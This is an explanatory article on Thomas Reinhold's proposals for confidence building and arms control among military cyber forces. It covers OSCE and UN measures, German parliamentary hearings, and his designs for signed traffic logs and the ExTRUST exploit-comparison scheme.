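# Thomas Reinhold on confidence and security building measures for military cyber forces

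## Why does Reinhold want confidence building for military cyber forces?

States that distrust each other use confidence building to make their conduct easier to understand. They exchange information about their forces and doctrines, name people to call in a crisis, and sometimes let the other side carry out checks. Diplomats call each such step a confidence-building measure (CBM), or usually a confidence and security building measure (CSBM) when it applies to armed forces. These measures date from the Cold War, when European states began to use them for their conventional armies. Thomas Reinhold, a German computer scientist and peace researcher, argues that states need similar measures for military units that operate in computer networks, as a first step towards arms control in cyberspace.

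Reinhold studied computer science and psychology in Chemnitz. From 2010 to 2018 he was a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), where he worked on the militarisation of cyberspace. From 2015 to 2017 he also led the "Cyberpeace" campaign of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. He received his doctorate from TU Darmstadt in 2023, in Christian Reuter's research group Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC). That year he joined the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) as a researcher in its cluster for natural and technical science arms control research, according to his staff profile, *Dr Thomas Reinhold*. PEASEC's page *Dr. Thomas Reinhold (PostDoc)* lists him as a former research associate who left in 2024.

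Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher, wrote the detailed plan for CSBMs in this field, not Reinhold. Gian Piero Siroli co-wrote an earlier version. Altmann's text, "Confidence and Security Building Measures for Cyber Forces", is chapter 9 of a textbook that Reuter edited. Chapter 10, Reinhold and Reuter's "Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace" (2024), refers readers back to it for the subject. Reinhold's own work covers the arms-control reasoning around the plan, much of it written with Reuter, and technical designs, some of them with Reuter, Philipp Kuehn, Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider. He also published an interview study with Helene Pleil and Reuter in 2023. His later publications include the book version of his dissertation and chapters with Reuter on verification and on artificial intelligence in cyber weapons. In the abstract PEASEC gives for the verification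 chapter, Reinhold and Reuter call verification, the practical ways one party checks that another keeps an agreement, an important part of confidence building.

### What a military cyber force does

A military cyber force is the part of a state's armed forces that defends, spies on or attacks computer systems. Many states call theirs a cyber command. In March 2021, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who led the German one, described its work to the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament (verbatim record in the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 80. Sitzung*, 2021). He said it runs and protects the German forces' own systems, gathers intelligence on opposing forces and, where necessary, acts against opposing targets. It also supplies the rest of the armed forces with IT and geographical data. Protection and reconnaissance go on around the clock, and reconnaissance includes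 a continuous search for weak points in the systems of possible opponents.

The search has to be continuous because nobody can mount a cyberattack without preparation. Elmar Padilla of the Fraunhofer research institute for communication and information processing told the committee that this preparation may have to take place in peacetime. Reinhold explained that valuable targets usually sit deep inside a network, so an intruder must first spy on, subvert and manipulate a series of other systems, many of which belong to uninvolved people. A state that discovers the intruder then has trouble interpreting the intrusion. Sven Herpig of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung pointed out that espionage, which states often tolerate, is hard to distinguish from the positioning of tools for a later military strike.

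Herpig's example was Stuxnet, the malware built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It did damage only there, but it spread to computers worldwide, including in allied networks. Herpig asked how Germany would react if it found American or Israeli software that could manipulate industrial controls in its own critical infrastructure.

### The argument from mutual uncertainty

Reinhold and Reuter begin with a problem that predates cyber forces. Governments judge one another by their actions, without fully knowing the motives behind them. Reinhold and Reuter call this "double contingency", a term from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann for situations in which each of two parties must act on its expectations about the other. When governments have little official contact, one may read another's arms programme or move near a border as a threat, whatever its purpose.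 A new military technology whose destructive power few people understand makes such misreadings more likely.

Cyberspace adds a difficulty of measurement. An inspector can count tanks and look up the range of a missile. For cyber tools there is no agreed unit and no agreed classification, and experts still dispute which of them are weapons at all. Reinhold and Reuter cite a definition of kinetic weapons by Peter Sommer and Ian Brown, who require that the user can control the release, can reasonably forecast the effects, and will not harm himself, his friends or innocent third parties. Much malicious software would fail that test. Other authors look at the choice of target, the attacker's purpose and the damage intended, but an analyst can establish those things only after an attack. A treaty that is supposed to prevent the attack needs a criterion that works beforehand. (Reinhold and Reuter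 have proposed one of their own, which rests on measurable features of the software.)

Governments also have good reason to hide their cyber tools. Most of these tools depend on an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to get into a system or disrupt it. If the flaw is not publicly known, the first use of the tool reveals it, and the software's maker can then fix it. Reinhold and Reuter therefore call such a tool a "one-shot weapon". It is most valuable while it lies undetected in the target system, so a state would waste it by announcing it.

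Reinhold and Reuter argue that because states hide their intentions, there is no measure of their capabilities, and secrecy benefits them, each state expects the worst and prepares for it by improving its defences or sometimes by building offensive forces. Other states then see the new forces but not the fear that led to them. In this passage, Reinhold and Reuter worry most that an accident or a misconception could start a conflict that nobody chose.

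Reinhold and Reuter's answer is confidence building, which they take from the Cold War. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe introduced the approach. It later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, including Russia and the United States. In confidence building, governments make small, mutual concessions. They open channels that they can use in a crisis before anyone gives an irrevocable order, and they explain their doctrines and the fears behind them. During the Cold War, specialists from hostile states also discussed how to secure weapons and their sites, since every government wanted to protect its own population from an accident. Reinhold and Reuter say these talks got around ideological quarrels and often started debates about slowing or stopping an arms race.

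Reinhold and Reuter describe arms control as a progression from openness about forces, through limits on weapons and their spread, to verification. Their main example is nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970 and had an international agency monitor compliance. By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had a treaty in force that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let inspectors check compliance. Reinhold and Reuter do not treat this order as fixed, and write that the approaches are not always compatible and that the right one depends on how tense the situation is.

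This history shows that modest agreements came before ambitious ones, but not that openness produced the limits. The gains were not permanent either. Reinhold and Reuter report that both powers left the missile treaty in 2019, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty on strategic arms and withdrew from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. More importantly for cyber forces, nuclear rivals had a rough idea of each other's arsenals and could reach a balance that both found tolerable. Reinhold and Reuter concede that cyberspace offers no such balance while nobody can classify the weapons. Openness there would have to work without the rough knowledge of arsenals that rivals had in the Cold War.

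A better reason for starting with openness is that it avoids the problems they list for established arms control in cyberspace. Arms control runs into trouble there wherever it depends on reducing the number of weapons, telling civilian from military use or defence from offence, assigning responsibility for an act, or monitoring compliance. Two governments can exchange doctrines, or agree on whom to telephone, without first solving any of these problems.

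### What Reinhold told the Bundestag

Reinhold put a version of this case to German legislators. The defence committee had called a hearing on the constitutional and international law of military cyber operations, and asked its experts for written statements. Reinhold (2020), in *Stellungnahme von Thomas Reinhold für den Verteidigungsausschuss am 14.12.2020*, noted that he was a computer scientist and no lawyer, and then set out seven concerns:

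1. Intelligence and military operations in IT systems endanger IT security worldwide. Almost every intrusion manipulates the system it enters, and nobody can see from outside what else depends on that system.
2. Even reconnaissance may conflict with Article 26 of the German constitution, which forbids acts that disturb the peace, because purely passive reconnaissance is hardly possible.
3. State demand for offensive tools feeds a global market in software flaws, and the flaws stay open in products that civilians use too.
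4. More activity below the threshold of open conflict raises the potential for escalation. Offensive operations require intrusions in peacetime, and the target state could take an accidental outage for an armed attack.
5. States have no specific and binding agreements on the limits of intelligence and military activity in IT systems, which increases the risk of misinterpretation and wrong reactions.
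6. Priority for offensive measures makes the shortage of IT specialists worse, at the expense of ordinary IT security.
7. The lack of arms control, and of technical methods for building confidence, makes it harder to contain arms races and reduce the potential for conflict.

Reinhold worries about the missing limits because attribution, the work of finding out who carried out an attack, can take months of forensic analysis. Attackers also sometimes plant clues that point to someone else. A government that can strike back and believes it must act fast will feel pressure to do so before the analysis is finished, and it may hit a third party. Agreed limits would give governments a shared idea of which conduct is unacceptable, though they would not identify the attacker.

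States lack a common understanding of terms as basic as "cyber weapon" and "cyberattack". Reinhold criticised his own discipline, scientific peace research, for not developing adequate concepts or technical methods to help them. He asked for targeted research funding as part of German foreign policy, to counterbalance the military build-up. His own designs contribute to this research, and include a way for an accused state to show that it plausibly took no part in an attack.

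The pandemic delayed the hearing until 15 March 2021. Other experts there supported parts of Reinhold's case without using arms control terms. Herpig wanted Germany to have a clear strategy for intrusive operations and to communicate it to other countries, to avoid misunderstandings and spirals of escalation. His colleague Julia Schuetze asked how, if another state discovered a German intelligence operation on its networks, Germany could convince it that the operation was not preparation for a military one. She thought more transparent and predictable German conduct could lower the risk of misperception.

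Commander Robert Koch, an IT specialist from the Defence Ministry, saw the technical facts differently. He held that military tools can be very precise, and that the early versions of Stuxnet had spread only within a narrow area. He considered attribution laborious but definitely feasible with enough time and care. Reinhold had used NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 through a Windows flaw, to show what happens when an intelligence agency keeps a flaw secret. Koch replied to that general line of argument that Microsoft had already issued a patch, and that the real failure was slow installation. Reinhold acknowledges the patch in a footnote to his statement. He leaves open how much harm an earlier warning would have prevented, but his concern about misreading doesn't depend on the answer, because even a precise tool can frighten the state that finds it, and a correct attribution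 can come too late to help in a short crisis.

The most direct doubts about agreements came when a legislator, Alexander Müller, asked about treaties on military cyber operations. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a professor of international law, said Russia had long promoted an arms control treaty for cyberspace and that he expected the effort to fail. He was unsure Russia would obey its own treaty and thought states with advanced capabilities would refuse to restrict their use. He added that verification and the necessary confidence-building measures are far harder in cyberspace than for strategic or conventional weapons. Daum said he knew of no plans for arms control in his field, though he could imagine it.

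At a Bundestag hearing, the Green legislator Agnieszka Brugger asked Reinhold about the possibilities and limits of arms control. He answered that its basic idea has always been to reduce mistrust between states that watch each other and fear what the other is planning. He had noticed a similar tendency in the hearing, where much of the discussion was about offence, and he wanted measures alongside it to calm things down. These could begin with an exchange of doctrines, which he said was already happening to some extent in the OSCE and the UN's working groups. He also suggested discussing a defensive orientation for the German forces, under which they would use all their tools to secure their own networks and use them offensively, if at all, only in very narrowly defined areas.

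Koch had told the committee that the distinction between defensive and offensive measures is of little help, since both draw on the same tools and training. He had also called secrecy immensely important to the success of cyber operations. He was answering a question about parliamentary approval, but Reinhold's proposal has to work within the same need for secrecy. A government can publish its cyber force's doctrine and operating rules without revealing any exploits. But the closer a question comes to particular tools and targets, the more an honest answer would harm the force's operations.

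## What would a cyber force disclose, and do OSCE and UN agreements already ask for it?

A government that wants to reassure others about its cyber force can start from rules that European armies already follow. Under the OSCE's Vienna Document, states exchange data on their land and air forces, announce large exercises and admit inspectors. The current version, *Vienna Document 2011*, took effect on 1 December 2011 and ended an eleven-year deadlock over modernising the measures. It is politically binding but not a treaty.

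In *CSBMs for Cyber Forces?*, a presentation for an OSCE webinar, Altmann (2021) examined which of these rules could carry over to cyber forces. The rules fill sixty pages and are so detailed that states even supply photographs of their equipment from the side, top and front. Altmann went through them chapter by chapter. He gave most items a plus, meaning they were relatively easy to transfer, or called them difficult to define or very intrusive. He noted that the OSCE's existing measures for cyberspace already partly cover others. One of those measures, CBM 7, is about sharing national strategies.

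| Vienna Document chapter | Version for cyber forces | Altmann's rating |
|---|---|---|
| I. Military information | Organisation and manpower | Plus |
| | Cyber weapons | Very intrusive |
| | Plans for deployment | Difficult to define or implement |
| II. Defence planning | Doctrine, force planning, budgets | Partly in CBM 7 |
| III. Risk reduction | Consultation about unusual or hazardous activities | Partly in OSCE measures |
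| | Voluntary visits to dispel concerns | Plus |
| IV. Contacts | Visits to bases, military contacts, demonstrations of new weapons | Very intrusive |
| V. Prior notification | Advance notice of certain activities | Very intrusive, difficult to define or implement |
| VI. Observation | Foreign observers at certain activities | Very intrusive |
| VII. Annual calendars | Yearly list of planned activities | Difficult to define or implement |
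| VIII. Constraints | Limits on large activities | Difficult to define or implement |
| IX. Compliance | National technical means | Plus |
| | Inspections and evaluation visits | Very intrusive |
| X. Regional measures | Regional arrangements | Partly in OSCE measures |
| XI. Annual assessment | Yearly meeting on implementation | Partly in OSCE measures |
| Conflict Prevention Centre | Support from the OSCE's existing office | Plus |

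Altmann gives almost no reasons for the ratings, but the way cyber forces work explains several of them. A state can report which brigade will receive new tanks, but a cyber tool isn't stationed at a base, and its most important deployment may be inside an opponent's network. A "plan for deployment" is therefore hard to define, and the owner would be unlikely to publish it.

Exercises raise a similar problem. States must give notice of land force exercises above a certain size. Altmann names no threshold for cyber forces, and the usual measures of size do not help much, because a small team may do more damage than a large one. Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, then head of the German cyber service, wrote in *Cyber Defence in Germany* (2019) that nobody can divide this domain into sectors with clear boundaries, and that troop movements are no easier to pin down. Foreign observers could judge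 the purpose of an exercise only if they saw some of the techniques in use, which the host wants to protect.

The plus for national technical means is more doubtful. In conventional arms control, the term covers the satellites and sensors a state uses to check on others without their permission. A satellite can photograph an airfield without entering it, but to learn much about a cyber force from outside, a state might have to enter its networks. Reinhold had told the Bundestag that purely passive reconnaissance is hardly possible. Such checking could cause the alarm that confidence building is supposed to prevent.

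Altmann's view of visits has also shifted. With Siroli, he had listed visits, notice of exercises and inspections among the measures that states could transfer to cyber forces. The 2019 abstract of his textbook chapter gave a shorter list of procedures that might be acceptable, which still included visits. The 2021 slides rate visits to bases as very intrusive. The grouping may explain part of the difference, since a single rating covers base visits, military contacts and demonstrations of new weapons. An officer's courtesy call is surely less intrusive than a weapons demonstration. The slides also give a plus to visits that a state hosts voluntarily to dispel a concern. The host of such a visit can choose which rooms and screens to show, a choice that an inspector with a right of access would want to make himself.

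### Why tools are harder to declare than doctrine

Declaring what Reinhold and Reuter call a one-shot weapon can make it lose its value, just as using it can. Anyone who receives enough detail to check the declaration could copy the exploit or report the flaw to the software's maker. A force can still follow its doctrine after publishing it, although other states may prepare for it.

Copying also makes the numbers meaningless. Reinhold and Reuter point out that established measures to limit or reduce a stock of weapons fail for code, because it has no physical form and people can duplicate it without effort. A state that declared forty tools could give each of them to any number of operators, or keep a forty-first on a disk that no inspector would find. Destroying a tool in front of witnesses would prove little if a backup existed elsewhere.

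The third difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list. Civilian security firms and military units use much of the same software and, as Koch had told the Bundestag committee, defence and offence draw on the same tools.

States could borrow a definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. In 2013 it added "intrusion software" to its list, meaning software that is designed to escape monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that then extracts or changes data or makes a program execute instructions from outside. Reinhold and Reuter note that this definition depends on what the software does and much less on the damage it could cause or the context of its use. That makes it workable for export officials, who must decide before a sale, but a military declaration based on it would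 put tools for quiet espionage in the same category as tools for wrecking a power station. Each member state also applies the controls in its own way, so two states' declarations might not be comparable.

A state could still name the kinds of effect its force trains for without identifying a tool or a target. Leinhos did so in public when he wrote that armed forces can use software to interrupt supply chains, corrupt data that an operation depends on, or restrict an enemy's command systems. Such a list gives an opponent little help in fixing vulnerabilities, but it also gives no indication of how well the force can do any of these things.

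### An illustration: Germany's annual return

Suppose a future agreement required each state to submit a yearly return on its cyber force, modelled on the Vienna Document. No agreement requires one today, so the German return below is invented. Most of its public entries come from Leinhos and describe the service in 2019.

| Line of the return | Possible German entry | Public or secret? |
|---|---|---|
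| Headcount | About 14,500 military and civilian staff | Public |
| Structure | IT operation and protection, reconnaissance and effects, geographical information, a joint situation centre, a software centre | Public |
| Budget | The service's share of the defence budget | Public in principle, since parliament publishes the defence budget |
| Doctrine | Operations alone or in support of other forces, under the same legal limits as theirs | Public in outline |
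| Exercises | Participation in NATO's Locked Shields | Public for this allied defence exercise |
| Tools | Exploits and malware held | Secret |
| Access | Foreign systems already entered or under study | Secret |

Germany could complete the first lines almost at once, but a neighbour would learn less from them than it might expect. The 14,500 staff include people who run the armed forces' IT, write software, produce maps and study what the local population thinks of a military mission. A neighbour worried about attacks would want to know how many people work on intrusions, and it could not learn that from the total. In the Vienna Document, manpower appears beside counts of major weapons, which help to interpret it. A cyber return would have no such counts. A breakdown of staff by task would be more useful than the total, but it would also bring Germany closer to revealing what it wants to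 keep secret.

Publishing doctrine might not reassure anyone by itself. Leinhos wrote that cyber operations are a conceivable way to open a conflict, and that the force could carry them out before conventional troops were on alert. A neighbouring state that read this would have reason to ask who authorises such an operation and what counts as a conflict. The Vienna Document's chapter on defence planning allows for such questions through clarification, review and dialogue as well as the exchange of papers, and for cyber forces these discussions could be more useful than the papers.

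Germany is also an easy case, because its generals write about their service in English and its parliament holds public hearings on it. Altmann says that dozens of states have built up cyber forces, which work in relative secrecy. For some of these states, disclosing an organisation chart might be a concession.

### What OSCE states have agreed

The OSCE already has a channel through which states could submit such a return. It adopted its first eleven measures for cyberspace in December 2013 (OSCE, 2013), and the record of the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) lists these along with five new ones, sixteen in all. The documents use the term "information and communication technologies" (ICTs) where other writers use "cyber".

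Under several of the measures, states share information, such as their views of threats (CBM 1) and what they have done to keep the internet open and secure (CBM 4). They also supply lists of national terms with definitions (CBM 9), which could at least show what each government means by "cyberattack". CBM 7 is the closest to Altmann's plan, because states undertake to share information on their "national organization; strategies; policies and programmes" relevant to the security of ICTs and their use.

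Other measures keep governments in touch. Each state names a contact point, updates the details every year and reports any change within thirty days (CBM 8). States hold consultations to reduce the risk of misperception and of "political or military tension or conflict" (CBM 3). They can use the OSCE's communications network (CBM 10), which its Conflict Prevention Centre maintains, and their experts meet at least three times a year (CBM 11). The remaining measures from 2013 promote cooperation between national bodies, use of the OSCE as a forum, and laws that help counter criminal and terrorist use of ICTs. The measures added in 2016 cover workshops, protected communication channels, partnerships with companies, critical infrastructure and reporting software vulnerabilities.

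Almost every measure contains the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily". CBM 8 doesn't use it for naming the contact point, but the practical notes to the decision confirm that the whole set is voluntary. Russia stressed this in its statement when it joined the consensus in 2016. Under the notes, states planned to exchange information by 31 October 2014 and every year after that, with each state making a single consolidated submission each time. Any state can raise questions about another's submission in the OSCE's working group or directly. Germany could include the public lines of the invented return in this exchange without any new agreement, which supports Altmann's conclusion that some CSBMs are possible under the existing measures.

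Researchers disagree about whether these measures cover cyber forces. Reinhold and Reuter write that they concern "only" the political behaviour of states and not the preparations of their armed forces. They still value the measures highly, because the OSCE gives states an established place to talk and the talks could prepare further agreements. Altmann and Siroli held that the measures include cyber forces without naming them. In his own slides, Altmann states that the agreed measures "do not cover military forces", but later says that CBM 7 partly covers the doctrine and budgets of cyber forces.

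The OSCE measures can be read as either including or excluding military cyber forces. None of the sixteen mentions armed forces, and the word "military" occurs only once, in the phrase about tension in CBM 3. But "national organization" in CBM 7 is a broad term, and the measure makes no exception for defence ministries. CBM 8 also provides for rapid communication at policy level so that states can raise concerns "at the national security level", which may well involve a military unit. The purpose of the measures also suggests that they cover military forces. The OSCE's *Cyber/ICT Security*, a general description of this work, begins with states' spending on offensive and defensive capabilities, from reconnaissance to the disruption of critical networks. It presents the exchange of policies as a way for states to "read" each other's intentions.

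The measures require much less. The only example in CBM 7 is cooperation between the public and private sectors, and each state decides how much information to provide. CBM 8 asks for contact details for the bodies that manage incidents, which need not include the unit that might cause one. A government could therefore comply by describing its civilian cybersecurity agency and leaving out its cyber command.

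So Altmann and Siroli are right about what a state may share in the exchange. But Reinhold and Reuter are right about what its neighbours can count on receiving, which matters more to a neighbour worried about a cyber force. No measure provides for figures on military staff, notice of exercises or visits to a unit. Altmann's entry for budgets also looks generous, since CBM 7 does not mention budgets, although "programmes" might include some spending.

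CBM 16 comes closest to covering the contents of a cyber force's arsenal. Under it, states encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. A cyber force that keeps a vulnerability secret for later use works against that aim. But the measure has no rule on vulnerabilities that a government has itself found or bought, so a state can encourage companies to report theirs without disclosing its own.

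### What the UN groups have agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small group of states that met in several rounds, was the first UN body to work on such measures. Dominioni (2026) traces them through the GGE's reports in *Confidence-building measures*, a history for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The first agreed report, from 2010, recommended exchanging national views on the use of ICTs in conflict, which comes close to exchanging military doctrine. The lists of measures in the 2013 and 2015 reports focused more on incidents. They included contact points and a directory of them, communication between national computer emergency teams, and national views on which infrastructure is critical.

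The 2015 report also recommended voluntary norms of conduct. According to Reinhold and Reuter, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, harm another state's emergency teams or use such teams for attacks, and should take steps against the spread of malicious tools. These norms apply to what a cyber force does, so a state can follow all of them without disclosing that it has one. The next group failed to agree in 2017, partly over how international law applies to responses to a cyber incident. The sixth and last GGE, which reported in 2021, separated cooperative measures, such as contact points, from transparency measures, such as voluntary reports to the UN Secretary-General and use of an online portal of states' cyber policies.

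The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) took the same questions to all member states. A first group reported in 2021, and a second met from 2021 to 2025 and agreed on eight voluntary global measures, four in 2023 and four in 2024. They are:

1. name contact points for a global directory and use it;
2. continue dialogue and consultations;
3. share information such as national strategies, policies, programmes and laws;
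4. develop and practise confidence-building measures together;
5. exchange information on partnerships that strengthen states' capacity;
6. hold seminars and training;
7. exchange information on protecting critical infrastructure;
8. work with the private sector.

The third is the global counterpart of the OSCE's CBM 7 and has the same gap, because a state can share a national strategy that has no military chapter. The fourth differs in purpose from Altmann's chapters on exercises, because states practise communicating with one another but don't give notice of what their military units are rehearsing.

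Most of the practical work went into the directory. States agreed to create it in 2022, and 92 of them had named a contact by the time the UN launched it on 9 May 2024. In June the UN's disarmament office sent the contacts a test message and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The first simulation exercise followed in March 2025. Helene Pleil, Reinhold's co-author on the interview study, found that measures with a concrete output, such as the directory, are easier to monitor than others (Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*). In a crisis the directory could help a government reach the right official in another country, but it contains no information about what that country's armed forces can do.

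A few states proposed that the OEWG's measures include transparency about cyber capabilities. Dominioni reports that the proposal won no further support, and the agreed texts leave it out. A proposal to make vulnerability disclosure a separate measure also failed, and the guidance on norms covers the subject instead. The Global Mechanism, a permanent body, replaces the OEWG in 2026 and keeps the eight measures and the directory. Its members may bring back the rejected proposals.

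## Which technical measures has Reinhold designed?

The OSCE and UN measures let a state describe its cyber force, but they give other states no way to check the description. Reinhold and his co-authors have designed two tools that would provide evidence. One is a record of network traffic that a state could present when another state accuses it of an attack. The other, ExTRUST, would let states find out which exploits they hold in common. No state uses either tool. The traffic record is an outline, and researchers have tested parts of ExTRUST only in a laboratory.

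### The non-involvement assurance

Reinhold (2018), in *Rethinking the Attribution Problem*, a memo for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, proposed that a state accused of an attack offer plausible proof that it was not involved. In most research on attribution, the aim is instead to identify the attacker. Reinhold and Reuter (2023), in *Preventing the escalation of cyber conflicts*, developed the proposal into a technical outline. Reinhold (2023) reprints that article as a chapter of his dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*.

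An attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in August 2017 illustrates the kind of crisis the measures are meant to address. The attackers got into the plant's control systems, presumably to cause explosions, but a programming mistake stopped them. Investigators blamed Iran because of earlier incidents and the hostility between the two countries, although China, Russia and Israel also had the necessary skills. Press reports suggested that Saudi Arabia feared an immediate second attempt, and the Saudi and Iranian governments had little official contact.

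The other incident was an attack on five Ukrainian power companies in December 2015, which left up to 230,000 people without electricity for one to six hours. People immediately suspected hackers from Russia because the attackers' internet addresses pointed there. Reinhold and Reuter point out that an address is weak evidence, since an attacker can work through somebody else's computer, but they do not name another culprit.

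Under their design, a state would log every connection that enters or leaves its military and intelligence networks. It would do this at its gateways, the servers through which a network exchanges data with the outside world. For each connection, the log records when it opened and closed, the addresses at both ends, the amount of data and, where available, the type of application, but not the content. Reinhold and Reuter exclude civilian networks because they do not want to create a surveillance system. To protect its secrets further, the state can cut off the last part of each address, so that a reader sees which network took part but not which machine.

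Nobody would trust a log that its owner could edit undetected, so each new entry receives a cryptographic signature that builds on the entries before it. Altering an entry later breaks the chain of signatures. The state stores a digital fingerprint of the logging rules in the same way. If an official reconfigures a gateway to skip certain addresses, the fingerprint changes and an examiner can see it.

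Reinhold and Reuter leave the storage period for logs to negotiation, with figures from the security company Mandiant as a guide. In 2016 intruders went undetected for 146 days on average worldwide, and for up to 469 days in Europe and the Middle East. By 2019 the worldwide average was 56 days. A log that covered only two months would miss the beginning of the longer intrusions. Because the entries are short lines of text, log files are rarely larger than a few gigabytes, and a state could send them within minutes.

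#### One accusation, step by step

Reinhold and Reuter describe a model case with four states. A is accused of attacking B. The real attacker is C, which has hijacked a server belonging to D, a bystander. The dates and the power grid below are invented.

1. B's power grid fails on 3 March. Its specialists find that someone had access to the control computers from 1 March, through a server in D.
2. B cannot follow the trail any further. D may refuse to help, the server may have kept no records, or B may have too little time.
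3. B suspects A, with which it has a long-running border dispute, and threatens to retaliate.
4. A hands over its gateway logs for 1 to 3 March. It can give them to B in confidence, publish them, or send them to a neutral body such as a UN institution.
5. The examiner searches the logs for connections from A's military and intelligence networks to B's grid or to the hijacked server's network in D.
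6. If there are none, B has a reason to hold back. If there are some, the examiner compares their timing and volume with the traces of the attack.

This procedure doesn't identify C, so B still has to find the attacker. Step 6 may also be ambiguous. If someone in A's army visited an ordinary website hosted on the same network in D, the shortened addresses would make that visit harder to tell apart from the attack.

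#### What a clean log cannot prove

Even if A's logs contain no suspicious connections, A may still have ordered the attack, because it could have used hackers with no official ties to the state or computers in another country. Reinhold and Reuter call these proxies and concede that there is no technical solution to them. They argue that a guilty state might still leave traces, because it may control the proxy from a monitored network, and because military operations often take years of preparation, during which the attackers keep using the same channel into the target.

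B learns little from a clean log if states usually attack through outside systems, because a guilty state would then usually have one too. Reinhold and Reuter give no figures for how often this happens, but they describe attacks through systems in third countries as quite common, which weakens the evidence considerably.

A could also leave a gateway out of the scheme. The signatures protect what A recorded, but they cannot reveal a connection that was never logged. B would catch the omission if its own records showed a connection from A that was missing from A's log. When the attack comes through D, B has no such record, so detecting the omission depends on what D kept. Anonymisation services such as Tor also limit the scheme, because they pass a connection through several servers to hide its origin. A's log can show whether A contacted Tor's servers during the attack, but not where any such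 connection led.

Even if A had nothing to do with the attack on B, it might refuse to open its logs because they could reveal that it was spying on someone else. B should therefore be careful about treating a refusal as an admission of guilt.

For these reasons, the assurance is weak evidence that a state did not carry out a particular attack, but it is more useful as a standing commitment. A state that logs all traffic from its military networks can no longer attack from them without leaving a record, and it can start logging on its own, without a treaty. Reinhold and Reuter argue that the value of the logs depends on the state's credibility, which it loses if later forensic work exposes a lie. So the measure would help most between governments that want to avoid a war but have no good way to talk, and would do little against a government willing to lose its credibility for a single deception.

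### ExTRUST

ExTRUST is meant to reduce the stock of exploits that states could use in an attack, whereas a traffic log is useful only after one. Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) assume in *EXTRUST* that states know a flaw they keep secret also endangers their own systems, and that a state will be more willing to disclose a flaw that another state has found, because the other side may already have protected itself against it. Disclosure leads to a repair, which makes the exploit useless in every stockpile. The difficulty is finding the flaws that states share without revealing the rest of any state's list.

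States first need a common way to describe a flaw. ExTRUST describes each flaw by its class of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function in the program. Software converts this description into a hash, a long number that is always the same for the same description.

Simply exchanging these numbers would not be safe for states. The team built a prototype on a blockchain, a shared ledger of which every participant keeps a copy, and found that a state could guess descriptions, calculate their hashes and look for them in its own copy without anyone else noticing. The team estimates that there are about 2^81 possible descriptions and considers this too few to be safe. A state interested in one product and one class of weakness would have to try only about 2^53 possible function names.

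The final design uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method by which several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Each learns only what it would have learned if a trusted referee had collected all the lists and announced the result. The comparison works like this:

1. Each state attaches two random numbers, called keys, to every item on its list. One key means "no match" and the other means "match". Only that state knows which is which.
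2. Each state fills up its list with random dummy entries to an agreed length, which hides how many exploits it has.
3. Each state sorts its list by hash. The joint computation checks the order and excludes any state that got it wrong.
4. The computation merges the lists into one sorted list, which nobody can see. Identical items now lie side by side.
5. It compares neighbours. If an item equals one of its neighbours, its "match" key comes out. Otherwise only its "no match" key does.
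6. It shuffles the keys and shows them to everyone. Each state recognises its own.

Take three states with three entries each, and let two-digit numbers stand for the hashes.

| State | Secret list | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 17, 42, 68 | Someone else has 42, and someone else has 68 |
| Blue | 23, 42, 91 | Someone else has 42 |
| Green | 35, 68, 77 (a dummy) | Someone else has 68 |

The hidden merged list is 17, 23, 35, 42, 42, 68, 68, 77, 91. Suppose Red gave item 42 the keys 5081 for "no match" and 2617 for "match". When Red finds 2617 among the published keys, it knows that another state has flaw 42, but not whether that state is Blue or Green. To the others, 2617 is just a random number. Red or Blue can then report flaw 42 to the software's maker. If only two states took part, every match would identify the other owner.

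States can also change what counts as a match. They might require that at least three states hold a flaw, or that particular states, such as China and the United States, hold it.

#### How long it takes

Reinhold and colleagues estimated the running time, in minutes, for different numbers of states and list lengths:

| Items per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
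| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The team used five servers and simulated the delays of a long-distance network. They timed a random calculation with the same number of computationally intensive operations, so the results are estimates rather than measurements of a finished ExTRUST. (The paper's text also gives the list lengths as 500, 1,000 and 1,500, which does not match the table.) Speed is not a serious obstacle, because five states with 500 items each would need about half an hour and the team expects them to run the comparison daily or weekly. The workload grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so a large group would do better to hand the work to a few neutral servers, if their operators do not collude.

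To preserve this secrecy, the final design requires states to run the comparison together. The team had originally wanted each state to be able to check for matches at any time without the others' consent, as the blockchain version allowed.

#### How a state could cheat

The cryptography stops a state from cheating by copying another's entries, withdrawing its own after submitting them, or secretly running a different calculation. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that a group of states could still conspire to add flaws and remove them from the results, but rule this case out for arms control.

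A state could also cheat by entering false information. In discussing the blockchain prototype, the team describes how a state could invent entries for rare software to test whether a rival has an exploit for it. A state could also pretend to hold a flaw so that its rival, believing the secret is shared, gives it up. Multi-party computation does not prevent either trick if the guess is right, because it ensures that the calculation is correct but does not check whether the lists are truthful. Separate research might help. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* describes tools that let a researcher prove they have a working exploit without revealing it. ExTRUST has no such check, and adding one would require linking each proof to the right entry on the list.

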